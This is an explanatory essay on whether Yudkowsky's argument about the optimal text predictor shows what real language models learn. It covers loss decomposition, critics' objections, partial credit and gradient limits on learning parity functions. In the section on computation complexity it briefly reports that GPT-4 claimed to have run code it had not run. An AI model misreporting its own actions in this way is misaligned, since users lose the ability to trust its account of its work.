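# Does the optimal text predictor tell us what real language models learn?

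## The argument that predicting text demands more than human ability

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and this is the first step in building the familiar chatbots. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to human ability, because predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. His argument rests on what a perfect predictor would have to be able to do. Real networks are not perfect predictors, and people who accept his logic still disagree about how much we can infer from it about real networks.

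### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word such as "door" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far.

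A prediction's score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average score over all tokens is called the cross-entropy, or loss, and is measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Training makes many small changes to the network's internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss on the current training text.

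Suppose a passage begins "She opened the" and goes on "door and sneezed", and suppose that each of those three words is one token.

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| door | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| and | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| sneezed | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average loss is 2.23 nats per token, and "sneezed" accounts for more than two thirds of the total. Doubling the probability of the right token always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2). Raising the probability of "sneezed" from 1 to 2 percent therefore helps as much as raising that of "door" from 50 to 100 percent.

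A network trained only to predict text is a base model. Base models are awkward to use. Given a question, one may continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. The assistants that people talk to begin as base models and then go through further training. Developers first train them on examples of instructions with good replies (instruction tuning). They then use reinforcement learning to make certain outputs more likely, either those that human raters prefer or those that a program can verify as correct, such as a number or working code. These later stages aim at something other than matching human text, so if an assistant outdoes every human at some task, the ability may have come from the later training. Its performance alone doesn't show that text prediction could have produced the ability.

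### The floor under the loss

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that across all the text, "She opened the" continues with "door" half the time, "window" a quarter of the time and "letter" a quarter of the time. A model that gives these words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent will have an expected loss of 1.156 nats here. A model that gives them their true frequencies will have a loss of 1.040 nats, the lowest possible. The first model's loss is 0.117 nats higher (the figures are rounded).

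This split holds in general. Write *p* for the true probabilities of the next token in a given context and *q* for the model's. Then

expected loss = H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*)

where H(*p*) = −Σ *p* log *p* is the entropy of the text at that point and D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth. The proof takes one line: replace *q* inside the logarithm with *p* × (*q*/*p*) and separate the two factors. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for every length of context and average the results. The entropy contains nothing about the model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

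This identity gives the three terms central to the dispute. The optimal predictor gives every token its true conditional probability. The irreducible loss is the entropy, which remains even for the optimal predictor. The excess loss is the divergence, the only part of the loss that training can remove.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) attributes the floor to relevant information that is missing from the input. He proves that no model, whatever its design or size, can produce an output that carries more information about the true continuation than the input does. A longer input lowers the floor because it gives the predictor more information. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that, over short stretches of simple stories and Wikipedia articles, each doubling of the context closed a fifth or slightly less of the distance to the limiting value.

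Only a real model's total loss can be measured, so its division into entropy and divergence has to be estimated. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and fitted the loss with a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size or computation. They took the constant as the entropy and the shrinking term as the divergence, which assumes that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. The method gave sensible values for small images but no meaningful estimate of the entropy of language, even with results from GPT-3, by far the largest model in their comparison. Later estimates for text rely on the same kind of curve fitting. Henighan and colleagues also found that image models kept improving as classifiers after their loss had almost levelled off,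 so a model can still have a good deal to learn when its divergence is small.

The irreducible loss is an entropy, so it includes uncertainty from missing information but not from limited computation. If a line of text gives the number 8,633 and then its two prime factors, the number determines that they are 89 and 97 (only their order is uncertain, which adds at most 0.69 nats). The same holds for a 600-digit product of two primes that nobody can factor. The optimal predictor gets the factors right, and any other predictor's failure to do so counts as excess loss.

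### Yudkowsky's argument

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted on 8 April, Yudkowsky (2023) asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and putting as much probability as possible on the next word of every text on the Internet. He argued that the difficulty of this job is not limited to the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of those texts. "GPT" is OpenAI's name for its series of language models, and Yudkowsky used it for models trained on next-token prediction.

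In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky described the view he was rebutting. On this view, developers are only training AIs to imitate human text, so the process can't make the AIs smarter than the text, and they would have no use for abilities that humans lack. One commenter reported hearing this from skilled Google engineers, who conceded when they heard one of Yudkowsky's examples. A newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, still treats it as a common argument that needs an answer.

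The simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever compiled the list picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy at any size. But the product comes first on the line, so a predictor has to recover the primes from it, and no one has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to do that when the primes run to hundreds of digits. Yudkowsky immediately added that GPT "obviously" would not manage this for primes of significant size. He used the example to show that predicting a text can, in principle, require more intelligence than its generator had.

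A hash followed by its plaintext is also easier to produce than to predict. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing it takes a fraction of a second, but a good one can't feasibly be inverted. Yudkowsky compared the predictor's job with that of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. To fool the second network, the first can choose a plaintext, hash it, and write the hash before the plaintext. A predictor has to work out the plaintext from the hash it is given. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the comparison in a comment, arguing that a GAN that had to complete a given text convincingly would face an even harder task than a predictor. He has a point about GANs, but the hash example still holds, because any system that must continue from a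 given hash has to invert it.

In both cases, prediction is difficult because the writer works from cause to effect but puts the effect on the page first. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, said explicitly that texts often describe an outcome before the details of what produced it, so a predictor that moves through the text from left to right must often work from effect to cause.

An argument based only on lists of primes and hashes would apply to a very small part of the Internet. Yudkowsky's next example, the scientific paper, is much more ordinary. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened. A predictor that has seen only the introduction and methods must put high probability on the right result, which is closer to the work of a very good theorist than to that of a scribe. News reports also describe events that a predictor must anticipate. The 2026 essay gives a medical example,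 which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors write case notes on patients with a disease that no one understands, such as a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later runs a fever. The doctors need only record this. A model can predict some of the notes from the rule that coughs and fevers tend to appear together, but predicting them more and more accurately would eventually require something like a theory of the disease.

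Unlike predicting primes, predicting a paper's results involves some irreducible loss. Given sufficient knowledge of the field, a methods section may contain enough information to work out which way an effect will go, but not the third decimal of the measurement, however intelligent the predictor is. The optimal predictor of scientific papers would therefore have formidable scientific ability but could not predict every result exactly. Nobody knows how much of the uncertainty in a typical results section better science could remove.

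Another example concerns time rather than knowledge. People take hours or days to write much of what they publish. They draft, look things up, and go back to fix the opening once they know the ending. A network gets one pass through its layers for each token, which Yudkowsky put at "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got" for GPT-4. A person can spend an hour writing verses for a rap battle, but a network must predict them as they come to achieve a low loss on them. Readers correctly pointed out that some people improvise raps, but few people write polished proofs or legal contracts that way.

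In the last example, someone asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." An imagined mind hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything you have ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. You made up the word without effort, but the mind had to work out a great deal about you to predict it. Even if it could also play you convincingly on a stage, that would not make it only as clever as you are. Yudkowsky made the same point about mistakes. A predictor has to know which errors a writer will make, and an actress who reproduces those errors on cue is not error-prone herself just because she can do so. He said he was not claiming that GPTs had reached the level of the imagined mind.

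"Mongo" is the most vivid of the examples and, I think, the least secure. With the primes, the context determines the answer, and the only obstacle is computing it. Nobody knows whether a person's posting history contains enough information to support a 20 percent guess at a nonsense word. If it doesn't, the difference is part of the irreducible loss, and the optimal predictor would do little better than everyone else.

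Yudkowsky drew two conclusions. The first was that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, because the task they train on is different from being a human and harder. The second was the claim about difficulty itself, which he called a "naked mathematical truth" and which drew the most criticism. He then clarified that he meant actual human ability is not enough for the task GPTs are given, not that perfect prediction is harder than perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved to solve. In the terms above, a model with exactly human abilities would still have excess loss on some tokens, so it would not fully meet the training target. This is hard to deny, although the examples differ in whether partial progress lowers the loss, and critics in the same thread thought the optimum was irrelevant to any network that someone could actually build.

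Seven months earlier, the pseudonymous writer Janus had made a related claim in *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus argued that what a model can learn from a body of text is limited by the structure of the world that all the texts together reveal, not by the ability of the most capable author. Janus allowed that real training might never reach that limit, either because some of the necessary predictions are too hard to learn or because the text in front of the model holds too little information to improve them.

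## What the objection says and who makes it

Most critics who answered Yudkowsky accepted what he said about the optimal predictor. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit called parts of the reasoning confused or wrong, but he agreed that there is no limit to how difficult predicting the Internet can be. He and others doubted that we can learn much from this about any network someone could actually train.

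Their objection is easiest to assess as a list of premises. No critic states all of them, and most commit to only one or two.

1. The argument shows a need for superhuman ability only in the optimal predictor.
2. Real models have limited size, data and computation, and they stay far from that optimum.
3. Shallow heuristics, which are rules that predict well from surface patterns without computing what generates the text, are enough to reach the loss that real models do reach.
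4. Tokens that only superhuman inference could predict are too rare to shape what a network learns.
5. Therefore the argument gives no reason to expect superhuman cognition from pretraining, the stage in which a network learns only to predict text.

### Which premises can stand alone

Premises 1 and 2 together are enough for the conclusion. If only the optimal predictor needs superhuman ability, and no real model comes near the optimum, then we can't use the argument to forecast what real models will do. But neither premise is enough alone. For example, if a model had to be a superhuman scientist to get even halfway from today's loss to the irreducible loss, it could stop far short of the optimum and still be superhuman.

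"Far from the optimum" may also mean two things: that a model has a large excess loss, or that it lacks many of the optimal predictor's abilities. One can be true without the other, as with the image models of Henighan and colleagues.

The premise about shallow heuristics doesn't depend on where the optimum lies. If a large enough collection of surface rules could match the loss of the best trained network, that loss would not be evidence of anything deeper. But a network might reach the same loss in some other way, so a critic who thinks that real networks are shallow has to look inside them or test them on inputs where the surface rules fail.

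The premise about rare tokens can also stand alone, because it concerns what training rewards. It could hold even for a model with almost no excess loss. If the hard tokens are rare enough, a model can miss every one of them and its average loss will barely change. This premise is hard to combine with premise 2, because a critic who thinks superhuman inference barely reduces loss can't also treat a large excess loss as the sign that a model lacks it. The premise also doesn't cover every way of becoming superhuman. A model might get there by combining many ordinary skills, each of which helps with common text.

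The conclusion in the list is only about Yudkowsky's argument, and it leaves open what pretraining will produce. A gap in his reasoning can't establish the stronger conclusion that pretraining will not produce superhuman cognition, just as a faulty proof doesn't show that a theorem is false. To establish that, a critic has to show that networks rely on shallow heuristics, that they will continue to do so at any size people can afford to build, and that common text can't teach superhuman skills either.

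People can also hold the strong conclusion without the objection. When readers of the forum LessWrong later reviewed Yudkowsky's post, one of them expected large language models to be a dead end but still voted for the post because they thought its point was valid. Another reviewer thought the question had become "academic in 2024", since developers were by then adding synthetic data and reinforcement learning to plain text prediction. That describes the products fairly, and the added training makes the strong conclusion harder to test on finished assistants.

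### How far real models are from the optimum

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, that we should expect it to think in ways very unlike humans, and that it would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he objected to calling the task harder than being a human. He argued that one can keep getting better at predicting text more or less indefinitely and that GPT was "not anywhere near the upper limit", so he didn't think the difficulty of the task meant much.

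He made two comparisons to show this. The first was between nearly perfect performance on each task. The closest thing humans have to a loss function is genetic fitness, and Christiano thought that nearly perfect fitness is probably harder to reach than a nearly perfect loss on text. The second was between the levels actually reached, where he thought that getting GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than doing the human task as well as humans do. He offered both as judgements, without much argument. If they are right, text prediction is the easier task at both levels, and it only looks harder when we compare perfect prediction with ordinary human performance.

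Christiano did not draw the strong conclusion. In the same comment, he wrote that training on this loss could produce "wildly superhuman systems". He also expected AI to transform the world well before models approached the limit, so he thought that how they do their most useful thinking would remain an empirical question.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post put the objection more bluntly, writing "I honestly don't see the relevance of this." The commenter granted that a perfect text predictor would have to be very smart, in a very weird way, but saw "literally no reason to think" that existing designs could get that good, least of all with a realistic size and amount of training text. The commenter's example was another case of factoring, from web pages that explain the encryption scheme RSA with worked examples. The commenter concluded that we can't learn anything about whether a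 GPT would be dangerous at a plausible level of performance from how powerful it would be at an implausible one.

Someone replied that which abilities can exist is a separate question from whether training is likely to find them. The replier was unsure about the second question, but argued that a system doesn't have to reverse hashes to be dangerous, and that models had become steadily more capable as developers made them larger, which is at least some reason to expect more. The commenter then conceded that there was evidence, but considered it too weak to be worth remarking on, because real-life curves that look exponential usually flatten into an S-shape.

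The commenter also said that the burden of proof lay with Yudkowsky. This is right for the weak conclusion, because anyone who argues from the optimal predictor to real networks has to supply the link between them. But the commenter also called it implausible that these models would become extremely good predictors, and that forecast needs its own support. The remark about S-shaped curves doesn't provide it, because a curve can flatten above human ability as easily as below it. The commenter did not claim to be confident that GPTs could never become dangerous, but worried more that developers would stop relying on pure prediction and add other components as soon as progress slowed.

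Neither Christiano nor this commenter explained in any detail why real models should stay far from the optimum. *LLMs and computation complexity* offers a reason. Its author, who had built AI systems for high-frequency trading but had never worked with generative models, pointed out that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the token is to predict. A model only needs to recall a name to complete "The richest country in North America is the United States of", but it needs a long calculation to give the result of applying the hash function SHA1 to a short string 500 times in a row. The author agreed with Yudkowsky that a perfect predictor of the Internet would have to be a superintelligence, and took this to show that no large language model could be one.

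The author tested GPT-4 on some calculations. It multiplied a three-by-three matrix by itself correctly when it wrote out the steps, but got every element wrong when it answered directly. These were single informal trials. In another, GPT-4 wrote that it had run some code, and the author believed this until readers' comments prompted a check. Still, the matrix result makes sense, because every extra token a model writes gives it another pass through the network. A model can't gain extra passes this way in pretraining, because it is scored on predicting words that someone else wrote and can't insert its own working in front of them.

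Readers pointed out that a fixed amount of computation can still be large. A bigger network does more computation per token, so it can handle bigger matrices, and perhaps even the 500 rounds of hashing for short strings. A person with limited time to think also does only a limited amount of computation. The author accepted that a larger network has a higher limit. The remaining claim is about problems where the computation needed grows very fast with the problem's size. With the best published methods, factoring large numbers is such a problem, and a network ten times larger could factor only slightly longer numbers. Nobody has shown that predicting the result of an experiment is like this. *LLMs and computation complexity* therefore supports premise 2 for the primes and the hashes, but supports it much less for scientific papers and medical notes.

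### What a limited system learns

In his comment on Yudkowsky's post, Kulveit said that humans and GPTs both have limited resources for prediction. They therefore face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to make their prediction errors as small as possible with the computation they have. His criticism doesn't depend on measuring the distance to the optimum.

Kulveit began with the human brain. Part of a brain's work is to predict its next sensory input, and this task has no upper limit either. A friend of his had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider that led to the detection of the Higgs boson. That work requires a model of what a complicated set of detectors and computers will output after a vast number of particle collisions. A perfect predictor of human sensory input would have to understand more or less everything that anyone can observe. We can't infer a person's intelligence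 from the difficulty of that task, and Kulveit thought the same was true of GPTs and their task. The differences that matter between brains and GPTs are in the data they predict, how they are built and the limits they work under.

He concluded that what a loss function "would like the system to do" tells us very little about what the system will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because they have so much to gain, but they don't get any better at it. He applied this to Yudkowsky's point about human errors. Some of a writer's errors are systematic, and often the simplest way to predict them is to reproduce the process that causes them. Others are random, and a predictor would waste resources trying to predict them. Similarly, a smart but limited mind would not put much effort into predicting a list of words it had been told were random.

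The lottery is a weak analogy for most of the disputed cases, because past draws contain no information about the next one, whereas a large number determines its factors. A later comment under Yudkowsky's post, siding with Kulveit, has a better example. It offers the reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. A proof may well exist and the reward is high, but the task is extremely hard, and trying it for five minutes doesn't make anyone smarter. Whether a network is in the same position depends on whether a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score. A somewhat better guess about an experiment does lower the network's loss somewhat, while five minutes' progress on P ≠ NP wins none of the prize.

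Yudkowsky's clarification that human ability is not enough for GPT's task did not satisfy Kulveit, who replied that a task has no difficulty until we say how well someone has to do it. He thought it uninformative that predicting text almost perfectly is harder than predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to live an ordinary life. With realistic standards, neither task is harder than the other, since people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 would fail to function as a person. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a human can't remember one, but this tells us very little about which of them is more intelligent.

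This is a good reason to be careful with the word "superhuman". Kulveit qualified it, calling GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all humanity, which no single mind could do. He compared it to Amazon's recommendation system, which recommends products to each of a hundred million customers better than any human could, although someone who studied a single customer in detail would probably beat it for that customer. So a network with limited resources isn't necessarily worse than people at everything, and we have to find out where its resources go.

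*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, an essay for the Halfhaven blogging camp, gives a pessimistic answer. According to its author, a network that minimises loss has to learn as many patterns in its training data as it can. It learns the common ones first, and most of them are worthless to us. Suppose we want a program that can beat any human at chess, and we train a network to predict the next move in every recorded game. It will learn how strong players win, but also how weak players lose and which openings were popular in the 1960s. The recorded games take up several gigabytes, while Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, fits into three or four megabytes. The author therefore estimates that the ratio of total to useful information is 1,000 or more, and that it would be much worse for text about the world in general.

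The author draws the strong conclusion that models that learn this indiscriminately "will never lead to superintelligent AI", whatever happens to their loss. The author also makes a testable prediction that newer models will barely improve on new games at least as complex as chess, even while they continue to improve on traditional benchmarks.

The chess comparison proves less than it seems to. A network can predict the games without storing them, so the size of the archive doesn't measure how much of the network they would occupy. Stockfish can be small partly because it searches an enormous number of positions while it plays. The author also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, as if getting better at one class of problems had to mean getting worse at another. But that theorem averages over all possible problems, including those with no structure. Real problems share structure, so learning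 to predict one kind of text can help with another.

The simpler claim still holds that a network of limited size has to share its capacity between the patterns we want and those we don't. How much this matters depends on quantities that the essay doesn't estimate. One reader objected that a very inefficient learner could still end up knowing more than any human, given vastly more data and computation. The author agreed that enough of both could overcome the inefficiency, and suspected that this would be very difficult but admitted to having no proof, which is a much weaker position than "never". The essay's long list of remedies that will fail also leaves out reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, so progress from such training wouldn't settle whether the author was right about text prediction.

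The same observation can also support the opposite view. Ward A, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that in "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care about the name of the country, while the loss counts "rainy" and "capital" in the same way. Ward A thought that GPT-4 still rivalled us at the things we care about, and compared it to a science fiction writer who comes to rival top scientists as a side effect of trying to write better stories. On this view, tests that cover only what people care about underestimate the model.

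### Two different criticisms

Some critics say that even a perfect predictor of human text would not behave like a superintelligence, because the text contains no superintelligent behaviour to predict. Given the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", it should continue as a human writer would, perhaps by saying that no one has found one, even if it could work out a cure. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal made a similar point about chess. A future GPT trained only on human games would become brilliant at predicting Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, but the chess engine Stockfish would still easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that if the game records named the winner before the moves, one could get superhuman play by starting with a line that says White wins. That seems doubtful, since the winners in those records are human too. This criticism is about what a predictor would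 show us, whereas premises 1 to 4 are about what a real network would learn. Both could be true, or only one. For example, a network might learn superhuman inference from text but never display it while continuing human documents.

Another criticism, which a commenter under Yudkowsky's post attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that a predictor's errors accumulate when it writes at length. A model learns to continue text that humans wrote, but when it generates a long text, it has to continue its own. Each token may take it a little further from anything it saw in training. If every token has a probability *e* of going wrong, independently of the others, the probability that *n* tokens contain no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, a text of 200 tokens has about a 13 percent chance of containing no error, and halving the error rate only doubles the length at which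 this happens. Other readers answered that a model can notice and correct a mistake, which the formula doesn't allow for. Even if LeCun's argument were sound, it would also apply to a model that predicted human text far better than any person could. It would limit what people can do with a good predictor, but we couldn't infer from it how much the predictor had to learn to become good.

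## Whether the argument needs the optimum or only room for improvement

Yudkowsky's defenders reject the objection's first premise, that his argument applies only to the optimal predictor. On their reading, the argument depends on whether a predictor that already has human ability would lower its loss further by becoming more able. If it would, human ability is not a natural stopping point for training, however far away the optimum is.

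### Lower loss above the human level

Yudkowsky's clarification that actual human ability is not enough for GPT's task fits his defenders' reading. A reader stated the point more exactly in LessWrong's review of posts from 2023. This reader thought Yudkowsky's post was only about the slope of the loss "at the location of a ~human capability profile", and granted that the minimum of a loss function tells us little about the loss a particular system will reach. That is a separate question from whether the objective stops rewarding improvement above human ability. If *L*(*a*) is the loss of a predictor with ability *a*, the argument only requires that *L* keep falling as *a* passes the human level.

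For many texts, a model's expected loss keeps falling as its predictions improve. Suppose a results section will report either that a drug worked or that it didn't, and both are equally common. A model that can't tell which will happen has an expected loss of 0.693 nats on the outcome. A model that picks the right outcome 70 percent of the time, and gives its pick a probability of 70 percent, has an expected loss of 0.611 nats. If both figures rise to 71 percent, the loss falls to 0.602. The same formula applies above 70 percent even if that is the best any human expert can do.

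Another reader remarked that this is true of almost all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. People do none of them perfectly, so a system trained on one won't necessarily stop at human ability. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

Needing only room for improvement makes the claim easy to defend but weak, because every imperfect predictor has room for improvement, including those that will never improve. For example, a program that predicts each word from only the word before it would also have a lower loss if it could forecast experiments, but no amount of training will teach it to.

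Kulveit did not dispute the weak claim. During the review, he repeated that he objected to one step in the reasoning, from "the task is harder than being a human" to "it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do". He said that Yudkowsky's step was not locally valid, meaning that the second statement doesn't follow from the first, even if both are true. To argue that GPTs aren't limited to human ability, he preferred his comparison with brains, which treats text as GPT's sensory input.

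Kulveit is right that the step from a harder task to a different way of thinking is faulty. As another reviewer pointed out, whether GPTs will think as we do depends mostly on whether their task is different from ours, not on whether it is harder. A harder arithmetic test, for example, doesn't usually require a different kind of arithmetic. But the claim that GPTs' training has no human ceiling doesn't depend on this step.

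A model's loss can also fall without the model getting better at what we care about. The essay *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that better prediction at first brings a model closer to the truth, but that later gains come from modelling people's falsehoods in finer detail. A model that knew more medicine than the doctors it was predicting would lower its loss by anticipating their mistakes, not by correcting them. This is a good reason not to treat loss as a measure of useful knowledge. But it doesn't show that models are limited to human ability, because predicting those mistakes may itself take superhuman inference.

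### Why a network may not find the lower loss

The reviewers' slope relates loss to ability, but training changes a network's ability only indirectly, by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights. It does this by gradient descent, in small steps based on how the loss would change with each weight. We can expect a network to gain an ability like this only if a series of small changes leads to it and the loss gives some indication of which changes to make.

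Christiano described a game in which this fails, in reply to a reader of Yudkowsky's post who asked why the difficulty of a task shouldn't matter far from the optimum. The game is rock-paper-scissors, except that you see your opponent's move, encrypted with RSA, before you choose your own. RSA lets anyone encrypt a message but lets only the holder of a private key decrypt it. Suppose the opponent chooses at random and the encryption mixes in random digits, so that you can't identify the move by encrypting "rock", "paper" and "scissors" yourself and seeing which result matches. Then you will win every game if you can break RSA, and a third of them if you can't, whatever you do.

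Christiano thought this game is easier than proving Fermat's Last Theorem in the sense we usually care about. He pointed out that it is also in some sense much harder, because optimal play requires breaking the encryption. But if you train a system on the game and it wins 33 percent of the time, you learn nothing interesting about that system from the difficulty of optimal play.

The game also shows that the room-for-improvement reply is incomplete. Suppose a website lists thousands of rounds, each with the encrypted move followed by the move itself. A model that gives each possible move a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 nats (the natural logarithm of 3) on each move. The encrypted text determines the move, so the optimal predictor has a loss of zero. All 1.10 nats are therefore excess loss that an ability no human has would remove, so the website passes the reviewers' test.

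But a network that had learned half of a method for breaking RSA would still assign each move a probability of one third, as would a network that had learned nothing about RSA. Their losses would be the same, so training would not favour the first. If the players were people who chose rock slightly too often, a network would learn that habit and then stop improving.

### Partial credit

A task gives partial credit if a small gain in ability lowers the loss a little. Easy tasks don't always do this. A program can easily hash a text, but one early mistake in the calculation produces a string with no visible relation to the right one, so a network that gets most of the steps right may score no better than one that guesses. Predicting the results of experiments is difficult for everyone, but it does give partial credit.

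Yudkowsky's examples differ a great deal in this respect.

| What the model has to predict | What a small gain in ability saves | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plaintext after its hash | Practically nothing | None |
| The first prime after the product | Something if a factor is small, practically nothing if both have hundreds of digits | Only for small factors |
| The second prime after the first | Some loss on each digit that the model gets by division | Yes |
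| The result of an experiment, or the course of an illness | Some loss whenever the odds are slightly better | Yes, continuous |
| A writer's errors and style, or the next rhyme in a planned verse | Some loss for each trait or intention the model infers | Yes, continuous |
| "Mongo" | Depends on what the speaker's earlier posts reveal | Continuous, if they reveal anything |

For the hash, we can calculate how small "practically nothing" is. Suppose the plaintext is a random string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a model that can't use the hash has a loss of 26.1 nats. A model that can also hash one candidate string and compare the result with the hash on the page will find the right string once in 209 billion lines. On the other lines, it will rule out a single possibility. This reduces its expected loss by about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per line. A network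 can do better on common passwords by memorising them with their hashes, since many web pages print the two together, but this doesn't help with a hash it has never seen.

Partial skill helps much more when the primes are small. If the list contains only two-digit primes, with the smaller one first, a rough sense of size is enough to place the smaller factor of 8,633 between 88 and 92, because neither factor can exceed 99. The only prime in that range is 89. Where 3 is a factor, a network can recognise it from the sum of the digits, and each further test of this kind lowers the loss a little more. This approach is hopeless when the primes have 300 digits, because there are more than 10²⁹⁷ of them and learning to test for one more lowers the loss by practically nothing.

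Once the first prime has appeared on the page, the model can find the second by division. A rough division gives the first digit, a more careful one gives the next few, and each digit can lower the loss by up to 2.3 nats. For two 300-digit primes, perfect division would lower the loss by roughly 690 nats, about half of the excess loss on the whole line. Dividing numbers of that length without writing out any steps would be very hard for a network, but division is ordinary arithmetic, and the network can learn it gradually.

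Yudkowsky thought that predicting "mongo" was mostly a matter of inferring who wrote the text. A model can also get better at this by degrees, since each trait it infers about the writer improves its predictions a little. If it has seen "colour", it can expect "centre" rather than "center". If it infers that the writer is a lawyer, it can predict many other words better.

The predictor stops gaining this credit before it reaches certainty. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* points out that a very large number of hypotheses about people's minds may fit the same text, particularly when the text is noisy and has many authors. Even perfect inference would then leave the predictor uncertain. A model that learns from a fixed body of text can't run experiments to choose between hypotheses, as scientists can. This does limit what any predictor can learn about the causes of a text, but it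 doesn't place the limit at human level, because human readers of the same text have the same problem.

### Learning when there is no partial credit

Computer scientists have used parity functions to study learning without partial credit. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of ones and zeros, then labels random strings "odd" if they have an odd number of ones at those positions and "even" otherwise. A learner sees the labeled strings and has to find the rule.

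There are eight possible strings of three bits. Suppose that the chosen positions are the first and the second. If you guess only the first position, the first and third, or all three, you will label four of the eight strings correctly. You could guess eight sets of positions, counting the empty set. The right one scores 100 percent, and the other seven score exactly 50 percent. Knowing that the first position matters therefore doesn't improve your accuracy until you also know that the second does. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that the accuracy of a guessed set doesn't reveal which of its positions are right unless the whole set is right.

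Multiplication hides prime factors in a similar way. If a product of two large primes ends in 3, the primes may end in 1 and 3 or in 7 and 9, in either order. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so the last digit of the product doesn't help us guess the last digit of the first prime unless we also know the last digit of the second.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to gradient descent. They asked how much the gradient depends on which parity function is producing the labels. If it hardly depends on this at all, then following it can't lead the network to the right function. For strings of *d* bits there are 2^*d* possible parities, and they proved that

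variance of the gradient across the possible parities ≤ *G*² / 2^*d*

where *G*² bounds the average squared sensitivity of the network's output to its weights. The bound holds for any network, however large or deep.

The proof is short if the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then the average, over all strings, of (output − label) × *g*, where *g* is how much the output changes when the weights change. Only the average of label × *g* depends on the secret positions, and this is the correlation between *g* and the true parity. Any two different parities have zero correlation, like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of *g* with all 2^*d* parities add up to at most *G*², so their average is at most *G*²/2^*d*. The paper also covers a class of loss functions for two-way classification, including cross-entropy with two outcomes.

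For 30 bits, 2^*d* is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret positions is typically at most about *G*/33,000. Each training example adds noise that can be as large as *G*. By a rough calculation, a single step would have to average about a billion examples for the signal to stand out from the noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network large enough to represent any of the parities. Learning slowed as they lengthened the strings, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance within a reasonable time.

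These results are strong evidence but don't quite prove that gradient descent must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. This is possible because the gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, and the information disappears only when we average over many examples. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) makes the same point and conjectures that gradient descent could learn a random parity quickly if someone chose the network's starting weights carefully enough. Developers don't choose starting weights that carefully, so this possibility matters more for the theory than for training language models.

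Networks do learn parities when only a few positions matter. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions. For every combination they tried, at least one learning rate (the size of each training step) led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Transformers, the design behind GPT, also succeeded but less reliably. In contrast, networks made no visible progress on 30-bit parities when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the positions at random, so that about fifteen mattered. There are 27,405 ways to choose four positions out of 30, compared with about a billion possible sets of any size.

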